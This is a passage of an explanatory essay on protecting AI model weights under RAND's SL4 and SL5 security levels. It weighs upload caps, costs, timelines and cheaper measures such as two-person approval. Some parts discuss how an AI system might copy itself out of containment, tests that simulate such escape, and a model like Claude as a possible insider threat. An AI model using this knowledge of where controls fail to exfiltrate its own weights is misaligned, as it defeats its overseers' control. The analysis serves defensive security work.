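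At 50 GB a month, the SL5 limit would allow 600 GB to leave in a year, which is 60% of a 1 TB model and twelve times the SL4 example. A copy compressed to 300 GB could leave in six months. But the SL5 limit also covers disks and paper documents, several people have to approve each transfer, and the SL4 limit on network connections still applies.

RAND also advises developers to base their limits on an "effective" size at least ten times smaller than the actual file, because a thief could compress the weights or take only some of them. On that basis, the SL4 allowance for a 1 TB model would shrink to 5 GB a year.

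Such limits are easier to meet when a model has no outside customers. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and five co-authors is meant mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, when more of a model's value comes from work inside the company. In a talk on data center security (*Security*, 2025), Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving its models at all at SL5.

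### The money and years needed for SL4 and SL5

RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, but it doesn't give prices. In a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. He thought commercial incentives might be enough for SL3, and for some companies SL4, but not for SL5, because a company that spent that much would be at a disadvantage against its rivals.

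Ladish didn't price SL4 separately, but RAND's staffing figure gives a partial idea of the cost. If each of 100 security staff costs $500,000 a year, the team costs $50 million a year, before any special hardware or buildings. For a company that spends $9 billion a year, Ladish's guess for SL5 comes to $3 billion.

The time estimates agree more closely. Ladish said RAND believed that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. He was referring to RAND's 2023 interim report, so that research would finish by 2028. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. In May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the group, said that the work needed to happen in one to two years and was probably about three years late.

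Money alone can't speed up some of this work, because chip makers need years to develop new security features. According to Thiergart and colleagues, developers therefore have to get involved while the chips are still being designed. Their draft assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

### Where developers stand

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, while others were still much lower. Both estimates are informal, and the newer one is more than a year old.

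Anthropic's security report of May 2025 is roughly consistent with this. The company had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles, just above RAND's minimum share for SL3, and had added more than 100 controls. But it aimed lower than SL3 on insider threats, because it left sophisticated insiders out of scope, while SL3 is supposed to stop insiders in general.

On RAND's scale, a cap is optional at SL3 and applies only to researchers' access. SL4 is the first level that requires a cap on every connection. Anthropic therefore began using a form of this measure earlier than RAND's scale requires.

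A developer with weaker security could do the same, but only after gathering its weights in one place. RAND accepts that at SL2 there may be untracked copies on the internal network. As late as May 2025, weights were sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to Thiergart. A cap on the data center's uploads doesn't protect a copy on a laptop, so finding and removing such copies is part of the cost of a cap.

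Once that is done, a cap can make up for many weaknesses elsewhere. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from stolen passwords to unreported software flaws. A cap in separate hardware slows network copying whichever of these an intruder uses to get in. Unlike a cap that exists only as a setting in a cloud account, it could also count as one of RAND's independent layers, because it still works when the servers behind it have failed.

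### The case for starting early

Greenblatt's 2024 estimates support trying a cap early. He gave it only a 25% chance of achieving its main goal, cheaply forcing attackers to break in physically, but a 60% chance of being useful without guaranteeing that.

Only the first of these depends on a model's lifetime output being smaller than its weights. For the second, a delay of days or weeks is enough if someone is watching for alarms. Models have since been smaller, relative to their traffic, than in his GPT-6 example, so 25% now looks high for a popular commercial model, though it is more plausible for one that a company keeps for its own use. The 60% has held up better. At least one developer has thought the measure worth adopting, but nobody has published a test of how well it works.

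A measure that takes a few percent of computing can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to work, when the alternative may cost a third of the budget. But RAND thought that some measures, including a physical cap, might take years. It recommends finishing one security level before investing in the next, with an exception for slow measures like these if a developer needs to climb several levels quickly.

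Delay also has value against a far more capable AI. Thiergart doesn't believe any containment could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely. She still wants strong containment because it would keep such a system from copying itself out immediately and give people time to find better solutions.

### The case against relying on it

Capable states can get around a network cap. RAND's list of attacks includes bribing or blackmailing employees, getting an agent hired, armed break-ins and military takeover. Guards and searches can stop some of these, but a company has little chance of stopping an attack by the government of the country it operates in.

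This objection is a good reason not to call a cap sufficient against states, but forcing them into physical operations would still be a gain. RAND points out that a state can use the same hacking tools in many operations, so each additional attack takes few extra resources. A physical operation needs people near a particular building, who risk arrest. The objection is also weaker for an AI system with no human helpers.

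Small models are a more serious problem. RAND warns that if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, rate limits "may cease to be tenable". A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so three copies would fit within one month's SL5 allowance. Secrets about how to build models are even smaller, and according to Thiergart, some are only a couple of lines of code.

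A cap may also create false confidence. Managers who hear that copying the weights is physically limited may put off other security work, even if the limit only delays an intruder by three days. RAND stresses that heavy investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere. Regular tests would reduce this danger. At SL4, RAND asks for a program inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. It also asks for a human team that starts from the server holding the weights and looks for ways out. Both tests resemble what an AI system trying to escape would do, and a developer could run them long before reaching SL4.

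### Other inexpensive measures

The table compares a cap with three measures that RAND or Anthropic describes.

| Measure | Main effort | What it stops or slows | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload cap | Compressing output, adjusting the cap | Copying a large model over the network, however the intruder got in | Small files, physical theft, misuse inside the data center |
| Two-person approval | A colleague's time for each request | A lone insider or a single stolen account | Taking weights from a server's memory |
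| Approved programs only | Reviewing software | Simple malicious programs | Flaws in approved programs |
| 24-hour wait for code changes | Slower updates | Quick changes made with several stolen accounts | Attacks that need no code change |

Two-person approval probably stops the most theft per hour of work. If staff make 100 requests a day for access to weights and each takes a colleague two minutes, approvals take a little over three hours a day. An intruder with one employee's account then can't simply download the weights. A developer that has neither measure should therefore start with this one. But approval doesn't help once an intruder controls a server that already has the weights in memory, which is the situation a cap is designed for. Because the two measures fail in different circumstances, a developer gains more from having both than from perfecting either.

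Allowing only approved programs is much easier on laptops than on devices with access to the weights. Anthropic uses this method on its own devices and says that, together with monitoring software, it blocks "less sophisticated malware". At SL4, RAND calls for a strict version on every device with access to the weights. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail the required security review because it depends on so many other programs, and that securing or replacing it would take a great deal of work.

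SL4 also includes a 24-hour wait on changes to the code that controls access to the weights. The wait gives several people a chance to see and block each change, so an intruder can't use several stolen accounts to propose and approve one overnight. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some code changes and uses Claude to help with the routine ones, which saves time but is less reassuring if Claude is the suspected intruder. A developer whose upload cap is still only a software rule could apply the same wait to any increase in the cap, at almost no cost.
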